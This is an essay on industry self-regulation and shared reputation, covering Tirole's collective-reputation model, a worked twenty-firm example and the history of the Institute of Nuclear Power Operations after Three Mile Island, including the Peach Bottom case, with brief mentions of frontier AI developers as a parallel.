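# Shared reputation and industry self-regulation: nuclear power, chemicals and AI

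## How one firm's failure can damage its competitors

In industry self-regulation, competing firms set rules for themselves and apply them at least partly through a body of their own. The rules are usually stricter than the law, and firms can usually choose not to join. Trade associations and similar bodies have run such schemes in industries including nuclear power, chemicals, shipping, brewing and banking.

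Several of the best-known self-regulation schemes followed a disaster at a single firm. US electricity companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations after the accident at the Three Mile Island reactor in 1979. American chemical makers created the Responsible Care programme after gas from a Union Carbide plant killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India, in 1984. Offshore oil companies looked to the nuclear scheme as a model after the Deepwater Horizon blowout of 2010. New York's banks policed one another through their clearing house long before the government insured deposits. Frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, now face the same risk that one firm's failure will damage the others.

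Most of the firms that paid for these schemes had not caused a disaster. They paid because they expected other firms' failures to harm them. After the tanker *Exxon Valdez* spilled oil in 1989, an executive at Amoco, a rival oil company, complained that his firm would "have to live with the sins of our brothers". Barnett and King (2008) quote the remark in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, their study of the chemical industry. A spillover is a loss that one firm's accident causes to other firms in its industry.

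### Why outsiders blame a whole industry

The standard account of this mechanism comes from *A Theory of Collective Reputations* (Tirole 1993), a working paper formally published in 1996. A group's reputation reflects the average of its members' past behavior, and it matters only because outsiders see only part of each member's record. Outsiders who could see the full record would judge each member on it and ignore the group, while no member would gain by behaving well if outsiders could see nothing of individual records.

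In Tirole's model, a buyer meets a new supplier each period and decides how much to entrust to him. An important job benefits the buyer most if the supplier is honest and least if he cheats, while a minor job has lower stakes. Some suppliers never cheat, some always do, and the rest are opportunists who weigh the immediate gain from cheating against the better jobs they will lose if later buyers find out. Buyers find out only some of the time, so they judge a supplier with no known history of cheating by how suppliers in general behave. The same mix of supplier types can therefore settle into either of two patterns. If most suppliers behave honestly, buyers trust anyone not known to have cheated, which gives opportunists a reason to keep a clean record. But if most suppliers cheat, buyers distrust even those with clean records, so opportunists gain little from honesty and continue to cheat,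 as buyers expect.

Tirole then considered a single period in which cheating is unusually profitable. Suppliers active in that period cheat, and because this damages their records, they have less to lose by cheating again. Newcomers have not cheated, but buyers cannot tell them from the older suppliers and so distrust them too. If the older suppliers leave slowly enough, the newcomers gain too little from honesty and also cheat, which leads buyers to distrust the next generation as well. A single period of good behaviour does not reverse this, though Tirole presents the asymmetry as a suggestive example, not a general theorem.

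His groups were countries with corrupt officials and workforces inside firms. Management scholars later applied the same logic to industries, though the fit is not perfect because outsiders can observe a company more easily than a customs officer. But disasters are too rare for a company's record to reveal much about its safety. Suppose one firm has a 1% chance of disaster each year and another has a 2% chance. Over ten years, the safer firm has about a 90% chance of avoiding disaster and the more dangerous one about an 82% chance. An outsider who looks only at accidents will usually see two clean records and learn almost nothing about which firm is more dangerous.

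In one variant of the model, outsiders judge the group as a whole, but the group can identify and discipline individual members. A car buyer, for example, does not know who built the car and judges it by the brand, while the manufacturer does know and can fire a careless worker. An industry body that inspects its members could play the manufacturer's role if its inspectors see more than the public does and it has some way to punish members.

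The public's ignorance of individual firms only partly explains this damage. Yue and Ingram, in *Industry Self-Regulation as a Solution to the Reputation Commons Problem*, point out that firms in one industry use similar technology and management methods, so a failure at one is real evidence about the others. They add that people are biased towards judging a group largely by its most memorable members, such as a firm that has had a catastrophe. Barnett and King draw on research into risk perception, according to which a small incident at a nuclear waste store can cause much more public alarm than a train wreck that kills many people. Everyone understands trains, but people see the nuclear incident as a sign of worse to come.

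Even a well-informed authority may penalise a whole industry rather than only the firms at fault. According to Barnett and King, the US government could not establish which firms had contributed to toxic waste dumps, so it charged all chemical producers a fee to pay for the Superfund clean-up programme. US water-pollution rules often set one standard for an entire industry, partly because a common rule is easier to administer. Activists create a similar risk when they target one prominent company, as they often do. That company may treat its workers no worse than its rivals do, as Nike and Starbucks found. Yue and Ingram note that campaigners may even prefer a responsible firm, since it is more likely to give way. Good conduct therefore gives a firm little protection from a campaign provoked by other companies.

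In 2002, King, Lenox and Barnett called this situation a "reputation commons". Firms share one when outsiders cannot tell them apart, so one firm's actions can damage the reputation of all. The word "commons" comes from shared pastures and fisheries, where each user can deplete a stock that everyone depends on.

### When a rival's disaster brings in customers

A firm can also benefit from a competitor's failure. Customers who leave the disgraced firm need another supplier, and a company with an ordinary record looks better beside a bad one. Yue and Ingram cite research on American brewing that found both benefit and harm. When one state prohibited alcohol, breweries multiplied in neighbouring states. When too many neighbouring states did so, the number of local breweries fell, because brewing had begun to look illegitimate. The parallel is loose, since a prohibition law is not an accident,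 but it suggests that firms may gain from a competitor's trouble only until that trouble discredits the whole industry.

The net effect on rivals can therefore be good or bad. They lose if the disaster brings fear, regulation and higher insurance premiums to the whole industry, and gain if customers leave the firm that failed. Much depends on whether outsiders blame that firm's management or the technology. Firms that offer close substitutes are the most likely to share the blame, but also the most likely to pick up the failed firm's customers. Share prices offer one way to measure the net effect.

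### What a firm can do about shared blame

A firm that expects its rivals' accidents to harm it has roughly three options. It can work with them to improve the whole industry's performance, so that fewer accidents happen. It can pool communications and lobbying with them, so that each accident does less damage to the other firms. Or it can try to distinguish itself from its rivals, so that outsiders stop grouping it with them.

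Joint communications by an industry's firms may help before an accident as well as after it. Barnett and King argue that if neighbours and officials already know what a plant makes and what can go wrong there, they will learn little from an accident and have less reason to change their view of other plants.

A good firm can't easily separate its reputation from its competitors'. Lenox (2003), in *The Prospects for Industry Self-Regulation of Environmental Externalities*, notes that if one company publishes detailed data about its pollution, outsiders have nothing to compare the data with, and the company may be criticised simply because it is the only one they can examine. Good firms can try to separate themselves as a group through a joint programme, but membership is a useful signal only if several conditions hold at once. The burden of joining must outweigh the benefits for poor performers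 but not for good ones. Somebody credible, usually an auditor independent of both the firm and its trade association, must check compliance (third-party certification). Outsiders also need a way to reward or punish individual companies. A government can help by making every firm report on the same terms, as the US Environmental Protection Agency does with its public inventory of toxic emissions. Outsiders can then compare firms, so each firm's reputation begins to depend less on its competitors' conduct.

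Companies switch between these courses as the pressure changes. Winn, MacDonald and Zietsma (2008), in *Managing Industry Reputation*, used about 6,000 newspaper articles and 86 interviews to follow forestry and salmon farming in British Columbia through two decades of environmental protest. The forest companies ignored their critics at first, but when public trust fell to alarming levels they banded together, paid for a $1 million advertising campaign and founded a new association to defend the industry. Competitive strategies that departed from the industry's line appeared in forestry in 1998 and in salmon farming in 2003. Theory had treated such breaks as a search for competitive advantage. Winn and colleagues found that some firms also thought they would not survive if they stayed with the group.

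### An example with twenty firms

A calculation with invented numbers shows why shared blame gives firms a reason to cooperate and also a reason to cheat. Suppose an industry has twenty identical firms, each with a 2% chance of disaster every year. A firm can cut its own chance to 1% by spending 2 a year on precautions. A disaster costs the firm that suffers it 100 and each of the other nineteen firms 20, after subtracting what they gain from any customers they pick up. The table gives one firm's expected cost per year in four situations.

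| Situation | From its own disasters | From rivals' disasters | Precautions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No firm takes precautions | 2.0 | 7.6 | 0 | 9.6 |
| This firm alone takes them | 1.0 | 7.6 | 2.0 | 10.6 |
| All twenty take them | 1.0 | 3.8 | 2.0 | 6.8 |
| The other nineteen take them and this firm does not | 2.0 | 3.8 | 0 | 5.8 |

A firm that acts alone spends 2 to save itself 1, so it will not act, even though its caution would also save the other nineteen firms 0.2 each, or 3.8 in total. If all twenty act, each firm spends 2 and saves 4.8 (1 on its own disasters and 3.8 on other firms'), which leaves it better off by 2.8.

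As the last row shows, once the others are careful, a firm that quietly drops its own precautions saves 2 and adds only 1 to its expected losses, so it gains 1. It becomes a free rider, benefiting from its competitors' caution without paying for its own. To hold the pact together, the industry needs a sanction that costs firms more than 1 for breaking the common rules. The sanction must be larger if cheating is hard to detect. If inspectors catch one cheat in four, for example, it must exceed 4.

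The pact can work without every firm. With seven members, each saves 1 on its own disasters and 1.2 on those of the other six, slightly more than the cost of 2. If one leaves, the remaining six only break even and have no reason to continue, so a member who foresees this may stay even without the threat of a sanction. In a pact of twenty, a firm that leaves can expect the other nineteen to continue. The thirteen firms outside the smaller pact gain 1.4 each at no cost. Lenox reports theoretical work with a similar result and argues, based on the chemical industry, that a critical number of firms may keep a programme going even though each would do better to free-ride.

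The result depends on how much a disaster at one firm hurts its rivals. If the net loss to each rival falls below about 5.3, precautions by all twenty firms cost more than they save, and if rivals gain from a disaster, they have even less reason to help prevent one. Firms also differ in size, and one that stood to lose 300 from its own disaster would take the precaution unprompted, because it would spend 2 to save an expected 3. The example also assumes that disasters happen independently, which would be wrong if one faulty component or AI model failed at many firms on the same day.

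### Whether voluntary pacts can last

The cheat's advantage of 1 illustrates the classic case against voluntary cooperation. Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that people who would all benefit from a joint effort cannot be relied on to contribute, because each benefits whether or not he does. Garrett Hardin's "The Tragedy of the Commons" (1968) applied similar reasoning to overuse. Someone who takes more from a shared resource keeps the whole gain and bears only a fraction of the damage, so everyone takes too much. On this view, only government control or private ownership could save a commons.

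In her work from 1990 onward, Elinor Ostrom replied with cases of fisheries, forests and underground water supplies whose users had made rules for themselves and kept them. She argued only that this was possible where users could negotiate, observe what each was doing and enforce what they had agreed. In some New England lobster communities, fishermen cut the buoys from the traps of a neighbour who overfished. Barnett and King add the business example of hotel owners at Niagara Falls, whose hotels survived better because they agreed to limit development that would have spoiled the scenery.

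Modern industries meet Ostrom's conditions less easily. A lobsterman can count his neighbour's buoys, but a chemical company can't see a rival's maintenance records unless the rival shares them. Punishment is also harder. Lenox notes that firms may not destroy a competitor's property, and that antitrust law stops them from jointly boycotting it or raising its prices. Even fines within a programme are likely to worry the antitrust authorities. A member that dislikes its penalty can also resign. In the twenty-firm example, a firm that resigns still saves 3.8 because the others are cautious, so the threat of a fine won't deter it unless it would lose something else by leaving, such as its insurance cover or a regulator's goodwill.

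A programme can be weakened by its own members as well as by free riders outside it. Adverse selection occurs when poor performers are especially keen to join because they have the most to gain from the programme's good reputation. Moral hazard occurs after firms join, when the protection of that reputation gives them less reason to spend money on earning it. Lenox calls members that join and do nothing laggards. He distinguishes them from leaders, usually large firms with most of their business in the industry, which tolerate the laggards because they have the most to lose if the programme collapses. A few loners improve by themselves and stay out, sometimes because membership would associate them with poor performers.

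Expelling members who break the rules seems to help trade-association programmes avoid adverse selection, in which the more polluting firms tend to join. Lenox and a colleague compared four programmes, using a sample of more than 4,000 US firms in chemicals, textiles, and pulp and paper. The more polluting firms tended to join at least one programme, while the cleaner ones tended to join another. The programmes that avoided adverse selection had a history of expelling rule-breakers. With so few programmes, this evidence is only suggestive, and Lenox himself calls the explanation speculation.

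Rivals may also distrust an offer to cooperate. After a scandal over a sweatshop in El Monte in 1995, several Californian clothing companies tried to form an alliance against sweatshops. Yue and Ingram report that competitors suspected a commercial manoeuvre and that the attempts failed. Such suspicion is sometimes reasonable, since large firms can write common rules that suit themselves and burden smaller rivals.

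A few hold-outs may matter more than the twenty-firm example suggests. In that example, each firm's effort adds a small amount to everyone's safety, so nineteen careful firms achieve nearly as much as twenty. *Weak Links and the Management of Reputational Interdependencies*, a study of European chlorine producers, argues that industry reputation is increasingly a "weak link" good, meaning its quality depends mainly on the worst contributor. If that is right, a pact that doesn't include the most careless firm does very little to protect the industry's reputation.

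### Less harm or less blame

The table counts only costs to firms, so it includes injuries to the public only to the extent that they lead to lawsuits, lost sales or new laws for the industry. Suppose that each disaster also does 1,000 of damage to outsiders that no firm pays for, and that the precaution costs 6 a year instead of 2. Each firm's precaution now prevents an expected 10 of damage to outsiders and 4.8 to the industry, so it is worth its cost to society. The firms will still turn it down, even if they cooperate perfectly, because it costs 6 and saves the industry only 4.8.

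Firms can also protect themselves from a competitor's disaster without making disasters less likely. In the original example, the twenty firms might each pay 1 a year for a joint publicity campaign that halves the spillover from 20 to 10. The campaign would save each firm 3.8 a year, for a net gain of 2.8, the same as from the safety pact. But the safety pact cuts the expected number of disasters from one every two and a half years to one every five years, while the campaign does not change it. The campaign also weakens the case for safety, because with the spillover at 10, a later pact on precautions would be worth only 0.9 a year to each firm.

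If one firm's failure hurts its competitors less after an industry starts to regulate itself, the public isn't necessarily safer. The chemical industry is the standard cautionary example. In Tuck School of Business' *Self-Regulation vs. Risky Business*, Andrew King calls Responsible Care, the industry's self-regulation programme, a financial success because other firms' share prices fell much less after an accident once it began. His other research found that the programme had not attracted the more responsible companies or led its members to improve. King worries that regulators and the public may give such programmes more credit than they deserve.

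Other programmes have done better at reducing harm. Prakash and Potoski studied ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management for which outside auditors certify firms, and found that certified firms on average pollute less and comply better with government regulations. King compared programmes and concluded that, to work as promised, they need credible sanctions, open information, third-party verification, and outsiders who know enough to tell a good programme from a bad one. The last condition is hard to meet, because a reputation commons arises where outsiders know too little.

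## Nuclear power after Three Mile Island: how US utilities came to inspect each other

On 28 March 1979 a relief valve stuck open in the cooling system of a reactor at Three Mile Island, near Harrisburg, Pennsylvania. The operators misunderstood the fault and made it worse, and part of the core melted. The accident destroyed the reactor, which had begun operating only the year before, but injured nobody. According to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Key Reactor Accidents, Incidents, and Anomalies*, the radioactive gas that escaped gave local residents no detectable dose above background levels.

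Valves of this kind had failed eleven times before, and nobody had told the rest of the industry. Jack Devanney, who writes a newsletter critical of nuclear regulation, describes a near miss about eighteen months earlier at the Davis-Besse plant, where a shift supervisor went against his training, worked out what had happened and prevented any damage. Devanney argues that if the operators at Three Mile Island had known about it, they could have closed off the valve and avoided the accident.

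Two weeks after the accident, President Jimmy Carter appointed a commission under John Kemeny to investigate. The Kemeny Commission found that many executives saw a nuclear plant as just another power station and cared mainly about its output. Operators had so many rules to follow that some believed a plant was safe as long as it met them all. The commission also found that plant staff lacked professionalism. It wanted a new regulator to impose strict standards, but it also told the industry to "set and police its own standards of excellence".

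Utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in December 1979, two months after the commission reported. Much of what the public knows about INPO comes from *Changing Business as Usual*, a chapter in the Oil Spill Commission's report on the Deepwater Horizon blowout. That panel studied INPO as a possible model for offshore drilling.

The title of Rees's history of the industry's reforms, *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), expresses the founders' reasoning. Rees wrote that the industry united "in reaction to a mutual internal threat, unsafe nuclear utilities". The federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), similarly writes in its *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* that utilities supported INPO because they recognised that any one utility's actions affected them all.

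According to Walker and Wellock's *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* (2010), promoters of nuclear power already realised in the 1950s that one accident could destroy the industry or set it back many years. Knowing that they shared this risk was not enough to make the utilities cooperate. Officials recalled that before 1979 each utility had behaved like an "island unto itself", according to Rees. By the end of that year, the Three Mile Island accident had happened, nuclear development had stalled and a presidential commission was calling for stricter regulation.

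INPO belongs to the utilities. Senior utility executives sit on its board, and members pay in proportion to the number of reactors they own. Its 2010 budget was $99 million, a little under $1 million per reactor. INPO matches industry salaries so that it can recruit people who know as much as those they inspect. Its first head, the retired admiral Eugene Wilkinson, came from the nuclear navy, whose safety record the utilities hoped to copy. INPO does not lobby. Its president at the time, James Ellis, told the oil spill panel that INPO could not act as an advocate for the industry, according to World Nuclear News's *Nuclear the example for safety culture*. Its members therefore could not use it for joint publicity that reduces blame without reducing accidents.

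### How an evaluation works

INPO evaluates each US nuclear site about once every two years. When the Oil Spill Commission examined these evaluations, the country had 104 reactors at 66 sites, run by 26 utilities.

An inspection team has about twenty members. Roughly a third are permanent INPO inspectors, and another third are on loan from utilities for eighteen months to two years. The rest join for a single inspection and must come from other companies' plants. They take what they learn back to their own plants, so the inspections also spread good methods between companies. Ellis said in 2010 that about 13,000 people had taken part.

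An inspection takes five or six weeks. The team spends two weeks studying data the plant sends in advance and two weeks at the site, then writes its report and may spend another week reviewing it with INPO's president. The team considers figures such as the workers' total radiation exposure, but it also watches people do their jobs, including operators in a simulator and, where possible, during the start-up or shutdown of a reactor. INPO avoids checklists because they would encourage people to believe a plant is safe once it has met every rule.

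Some of INPO's notes from December 1985 are available because the president of the Philadelphia Electric Company forwarded them to the NRC (Austin 1988). At the company's Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, inspectors watched one shift hand over to the next. One control-room supervisor did not know whether a pump had run the previous evening, and another wrongly thought a different pump was out of service. Some junior operators handed over in unauthorised places or to the wrong person, and some read unauthorised material on duty. The inspectors concluded that managers were not supervising their staff closely enough.

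At the end of an evaluation, INPO grades the site from 1 (best) to 5. At the time of the Oil Spill Commission's inquiry, about 40% of sites had a 1, 40 to 50% had a 2, and 10 to 15% had a 3 or 4. INPO had last given a 5 in the late 1980s. INPO sends the results only to utility chief executives and site managers, though the utilities' insurer may look at the grades. The plant must reply with a plan for dealing with each problem. INPO also shares useful lessons with the whole industry on a private website, after removing the plant's name.

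### What a bad grade costs a utility

Once a year, usually in November, INPO's president privately shows the chief executives every site's grade. An executive whose plant has a grade of 4 must explain it on the spot. At a larger dinner, INPO names only the plants with a grade of 1 and congratulates them. Claims Journal (2010) reported that executives must attend a meeting on the evaluations, where those with poor plants face detailed questions from their peers. Michael Morris, chairman of American Electric Power, told the magazine that he always knew what was happening at his company's two nuclear reactors but was less sure about two of its coal-fired units.

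Embarrassment works in that room because the audience is well informed and everyone in it stands to lose from a bad plant. INPO is like the car manufacturer in Tirole's model, which can identify a careless worker even though its customers cannot. The executives also have a reason to help a struggling plant, and some offer to lend it staff. In INPO's early years they had little to gain from such a plant's failure, because most American utilities held local monopolies and a disgraced company's customers could not switch to a neighbour.

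If a chief executive does not respond, INPO's president can take the matter to the company's board of directors. In a separate review, INPO evaluates and accredits each utility's training programmes every two years. Training is one way for operators to learn from other plants. In April 1986, INPO's president complained to Philadelphia Electric's top executives about a mistake with control rods at Peach Bottom. Similar incidents had already happened at other plants, but the company had not taught its operators about them.

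Insurance gives utilities a financial reason to seek good grades from INPO and makes it hard for them to leave. US nuclear utilities insure their plants through Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), a mutual company. NEIL checks the grades at INPO's office and charges less to insure plants with top grades. It also requires each policyholder either to be an active member of INPO or to show how it will obtain equivalent oversight. No utility had ever chosen the second option when the Oil Spill Commission reported.

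The law makes NEIL's rule more powerful. Utilities must carry at least $1.06 billion of property insurance at each reactor site, and only NEIL provides it, according to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*. A utility that resigned from INPO could therefore lose insurance the law requires. This may be a worse sanction than any it would escape by resigning, whereas members of most voluntary programmes can avoid sanctions by leaving.

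The NRC can fine a utility or order it to shut a reactor. INPO has no such power, but it meets NRC officials four times a year and tells them if it finds serious problems at a particular plant. World Nuclear News reported that during INPO's first fifteen years, it persuaded some companies to shut plants or delay their start-up until they had dealt with specific safety problems. An executive who refused had to consider what the NRC would do if it found out.

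### Peach Bottom: three years of warnings

The Peach Bottom plant shows how these sanctions worked when management resisted them. INPO's president, Zack Pate, described the history in a January 1988 letter to Philadelphia Electric's board. The letter is in the file that Austin sent to the NRC.

In December 1984 inspectors found that performance was declining and that managers were unwilling to confront staff about poor work. INPO returned earlier than usual, in December 1985, and gave the plant a 5, the lowest grade. Only three others of the 44 plants evaluated since the previous inspection had received it. The inspectors listed 431 deficiencies. At the closing meeting the company's executives successfully challenged four or five of them, and the discussion tended to dwell on those. Pate later wrote to the chief executive, James Everett, that the company's managers were using their experience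 to defend the status quo. Everett replied that they had raised objections to help INPO improve its inspections. He accepted that the plant needed significant improvement and promised to make it one of the highest rated.

The grade of 5 did not trigger a shutdown in 1986, although the Oil Spill Commission described a 5 as a grade that does. INPO sent a team to check progress in April. In June the NRC imposed a $200,000 penalty for violations that resulted from operators' errors, according to an NRC account of the case. INPO inspected again in October, saw some improvement and raised the grade to 4.

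Five months later, on 31 March 1987, the NRC ordered the company to shut both reactors because operators had been sleeping in the control room. Stello (1988), in *Proposed Enforcement Actions Against Philadelphia Electric Company*, explained that the NRC acted on information it had received that month and then confirmed. Pate credited six General Electric engineers whom the company had hired to make its operators more professional. They complained to managers without success, then went to the NRC. These accounts from the time, including Pate's own, contradict the Oil Spill Commission, which credited INPO's inspectors with reporting the sleeping and prompting the shutdown. INPO had criticised lax supervision for more than two years, but nothing in Pate's chronology suggests that it knew operators were sleeping.

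After the shutdown Everett asked INPO to form a panel of five advisers from the industry. The panel soon objected that the company refused to accept that headquarters was at all to blame. In August the company sent a recovery plan to the NRC without properly reviewing it with the panel. That month Pate told a board committee that any improvements were unlikely to last, because the company's basic approach to running nuclear plants had not changed. In September the NRC's chairman, Lando Zech, publicly rebuked the executives. His spokesman called it the strongest "tongue-lashing" he had heard Zech give, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1987). INPO inspected the plant again that month and put its rating back to 5. When the team presented its findings in October, Everett asked, in effect, why INPO was telling him about all these problems when the company had just reorganised.

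In December INPO demanded to see the company's interviews with staff, and the company agreed only after a long argument. Witnesses described an occasion when everyone in the control room was asleep, as well as video games and rubber-band fights.

Pate wrote his letter on 11 January 1988. He called the situation "an embarrassment to the industry and to the nation" and blamed corporate management. He noted that the company had removed operators and plant managers from their jobs, while nobody at headquarters appeared to have been held accountable. He also criticised the many new watchdogs and committees with which the company hoped to satisfy the NRC, because he thought they weakened the managers who ought to be responsible. He asked for copies to go to every director, to NEIL, to the other utilities that owned part of Peach Bottom and to the NRC's chairman.

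Austin forwarded the letter to the NRC on 29 January, commenting that it raised "no new substantive issues". He resigned on 3 February, according to Three Mile Island Alert (2019), a campaign group. By August Joseph Paquette was the company's new chief executive, as a letter from the Commonwealth of Pennsylvania (1988) shows. Executives elsewhere concluded that INPO had a lot of clout.

Pressure from both peers and the NRC helped to force out the company's management. Three years of private meetings and low grades had achieved little. The executives lost their jobs after the NRC had closed the plant, while the company needed the NRC's permission to reopen it. By then, INPO had also taken its criticism to the company's directors and asked them to share it with the insurer and the co-owners. According to an NRC assessment, the company produced a comprehensive response only after "considerable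 prodding" by the NRC and outside organisations.

### Did shared liability create INPO?

US utilities are also legally required to help pay for each other's accidents. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 limits what a nuclear operator can owe the public after an accident. According to the NRC's figures for 2025, each site has $500 million of private liability insurance, which pays first. If covered damages exceed that amount, the owners of all 95 reactors in the scheme share the excess equally, up to about $158 million per reactor, or about $15 billion in total. Utilities pay this "retrospective premium" only after an accident.

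Suppose an accident causes $2.4 billion of covered damage. Private insurance pays the first $500 million. Reactor owners split the remaining $1.9 billion, at $20 million for each of the 95 reactors, so a company with ten reactors owes $200 million even if the accident happened at someone else's plant. The law in effect creates a spillover, which the company can reduce only by making other companies' accidents less likely or less severe.

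Devanney argues that this liability led utilities to create INPO. In his account, they realized only after Three Mile Island that they were each other's insurers and that the Act had bound them into a "suicide pact". This would explain why they chose to inspect each other. If they had worried only about bad publicity, they might have paid for advertising instead, though it would not have reduced what they owed in damages after an accident.

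The accident itself gives the argument less support. Three Mile Island cost the insurers about $71 million in claims and legal expenses. This was within the first layer of cover, then $140 million, so no other utility had to pay a retrospective premium. The possible bill was also much smaller in 1979, because the 1975 amendments to the Act, which introduced these premiums, capped them at $5 million per reactor. The halt in nuclear development and the prospect of stricter regulation threatened utilities whether or not anyone claimed damages.

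Devanney is right that a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance. But the insurer that requires membership, NEIL, covers damage to the plants themselves, while Price-Anderson covers harm to the public. The NRC began requiring insurance for on-site damage only after Three Mile Island, because it feared that an owner might be unable to pay for its own clean-up. Insurance therefore better explains why utilities stay in INPO than why they founded it. Retrospective premiums may have strengthened their commitment as the sums grew.

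Devanney also objects that large utilities control INPO and don't want new competitors, and that, as a monopoly, it has become bloated and obsessed with paperwork. He would have inspectors report directly to insurers and let plants choose between competing inspection services. Plants would then have a reason to look for lenient inspectors, so his proposal depends on insurers rejecting them.

### Why the grades are secret

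People who live near a reactor cannot find out how INPO grades it. The main argument for secrecy is that inspectors rely on what employees tell them, and employees may say less if their words could become public. Public grades would also give companies more reason to dispute them, which Philadelphia Electric's executives did even in private.

The courts considered the argument about candour in a case about other INPO documents. INPO compiles reports on significant events at nuclear plants, drawing partly on frank comments by employees, and circulates them within the industry. It gave them to the NRC on condition that the agency would not pass them on without INPO's consent. In 1984 a campaign group, the Critical Mass Energy Project, requested them under the Freedom of Information Act. The NRC refused, citing an exemption for confidential commercial information, and the group sued.

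At first the outcome depended on whether publishing the reports would do harm. A trial judge sided with the NRC in 1986. An appeal panel reversed his ruling the next year and required the agency to show in detail how disclosure would impair its ability to obtain such reports, according to the Justice Department's *Significant New Decisions*. The NRC had the legal power to demand the reports from the utilities, so it could not simply claim that it would stop receiving them. In 1991 another panel asked for testimony from ordinary employees about whether confidentiality affected their willingness to talk to INPO.

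The full D.C. Circuit then reheard the case, and its ruling made that testimony unnecessary. In *Critical Mass Energy Project v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1992), the court held by seven to four that information given to the government voluntarily is confidential if its provider would not normally release it to the public. INPO did not normally release its reports, so they stayed secret. In March 1993, the Supreme Court declined to review the decision, according to the Justice Department. The courts had protected INPO's secrecy without establishing whether employees would have said less without it.

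Critics reply that secrecy makes it impossible for outsiders to judge INPO itself. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an American campaign group, has at times accused both INPO and the NRC of inspecting some plants with too little rigour. It has also asked whether INPO can be impartial when the industry pays for it. Published grades would help people answer such questions. The secrecy may not be complete. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences reports that the financial community uses INPO's ratings to assess utility shares, so some investors may have information about a plant that its neighbours lack.

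Keeping the grades secret also keeps the industry's reputation shared. A utility with excellent plants cannot publicize its grades to set itself apart, so it remains exposed to the worst operator's mistakes and has a strong reason to police that operator. Publishing the grades would weaken this reason but give each company a separate reason to improve its own plants. Peach Bottom offers some evidence for openness. The engineers who exposed the sleeping operators went to the regulator, and the president resigned only after INPO's criticism became known outside the industry.

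### The World Association of Nuclear Operators

The Chernobyl disaster of April 1986 showed that an accident in one country could harm health in others and damage the prospects of nuclear power everywhere. It too had precedents. Events at Soviet reactors near Leningrad in 1975 and at Ignalina, Lithuania, in 1983 had revealed problems with the design, but designers, operators and regulators had essentially ignored them. After Chernobyl the industry created the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) as a "global INPO".

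WANO has much weaker powers than INPO. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences judged in 2012 that WANO lacked real authority and mainly shared information, which the academy considered necessary but insufficient. The academy also found that WANO had no effective financial incentive comparable to INPO's grades, which affect insurance premiums. WANO's members answer to many national regulators, so it cannot count on a single authority to act when an operator ignores its advice.

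Operators in different countries may also feel less like hostages of each other. After Chernobyl, Western companies could tell themselves that the reactor was a Soviet design, run by a very different organisation. They could not say the same after the 2011 Fukushima accident, because companies around the world ran reactors of the same design.

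## Whether INPO made reactors safer

*A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) notes that the United States has not had a nuclear accident since Three Mile Island. This record is weaker evidence that INPO made reactors safer than it seems. About a hundred reactors running for 45 years gives roughly 4,500 reactor-years. If each reactor had a 1 in 10,000 chance of a serious accident every year, there would be a 64% chance of no accident over that period. If the risk were twice as high, the chance would still be 41%. A clean record would therefore be unsurprising whether INPO halved the risk or left it unchanged.

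Smaller events happen often enough to count. The best known is the unplanned automatic shutdown, or scram, in which the protection system stops the reactor because something has gone wrong. Electricity Forum's *U.S. Nuclear Energy Industry Retains Excellent Safety Rating* reports that 2002 was the sixth year running in which more than half of US plants had none. The industry's goal for 2005 was one per plant. Mike Evans, then INPO's president, said the indicators reflected more than twenty years of continuous improvement.

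The worldwide record is weaker. WANO counts scrams per 7,000 hours of operation (a little under ten months of continuous running) and tracks how much of its potential output each plant has available. In an August 2011 talk, *Post-Fukushima WANO*, WANO's managing director said that its indicators had improved over twenty years but had stalled for the last five, and that the gap between the best and worst quarters of plants had not closed (Felgate, 2011). The worst quarter matters most in an industry that shares one reputation, and a median of zero scrams, like the American one, does not show how the worst plants are doing.

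### What else changed after 1979

INPO began work while much else about nuclear power was changing. After Three Mile Island, the NRC set new requirements for crucial equipment and began to treat operators' performance as part of a plant's safety (Blandford and May 2012, *Lessons Learned from "Lessons Learned"*). The National Academies' *The Regulatory Environment* lists state utility commissions, environmental agencies, independent standard-setters and the liability system alongside INPO as constraints on utilities. Operators also gained experience, some reactors changed owners, and others closed. Closures would raise the industry's average safety if the closed reactors were less safe than the rest, even if no other plant changed.

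Utilities also had a commercial reason to improve, with or without pressure from their peers. Jeff Place, an INPO executive, told Camacho that recovering from even a very simple scram, or reactor trip, costs roughly $10 million.

Researchers usually separate such causes by comparing plants that were exposed to a change with plants that were not. This works tolerably well for a change of owner, because reactors were sold in different years and can be compared with those that had not been sold. It works badly for INPO, which arrived across the whole industry at about the same time as the NRC's new rules. Every US utility with a nuclear plant belongs to INPO, so there is no group of similar American reactors outside it to use for comparison.

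A researcher with access to INPO's grades could run a narrower test, such as checking whether plants improved faster after a bad grade. But a plant graded in an unusually bad year would probably do better the next year anyway. The grades are also secret, so outsiders cannot run the test.

Khan (1998) tried to get around the missing comparison with a simulation. Her master's thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), *The impact of INPO on plant performance and operations*, modelled how information moves between INPO and the rest of the industry. She connected this to an existing model of a single nuclear utility, to represent what the utility learns from INPO. The method, system dynamics, tracks quantities that build up or run down over time and how they affect each other. For example, a backlog of repairs might lead to more breakdowns, which take up staff time and so lengthen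 the backlog. Advice from other plants could interrupt this cycle.

Camacho summarises the result as fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full output, even where INPO had acted for safety rather than efficiency. That supports INPO's claim that safety can pay for itself. But a simulation's results depend on its assumptions, including how much a utility learns from each piece of advice. Khan's model can show how INPO might have produced the improvement, but not whether it would have happened without INPO.

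Fewer scrams also may not mean a lower risk of disaster. Blandford and May reviewed how the industry responded to past accidents and found that it more often adopted lessons that also made plants more efficient, such as better operating procedures. It was slower to adopt those that required immediate spending to avoid an uncertain disaster, such as better flood defences. INPO's effect, whatever its size, is therefore likely to be largest where safety measures also raise profits. This is true of reducing scrams, but not of the two best-known cases against peer inspection.

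### Davis-Besse: a top grade and a hole in the reactor

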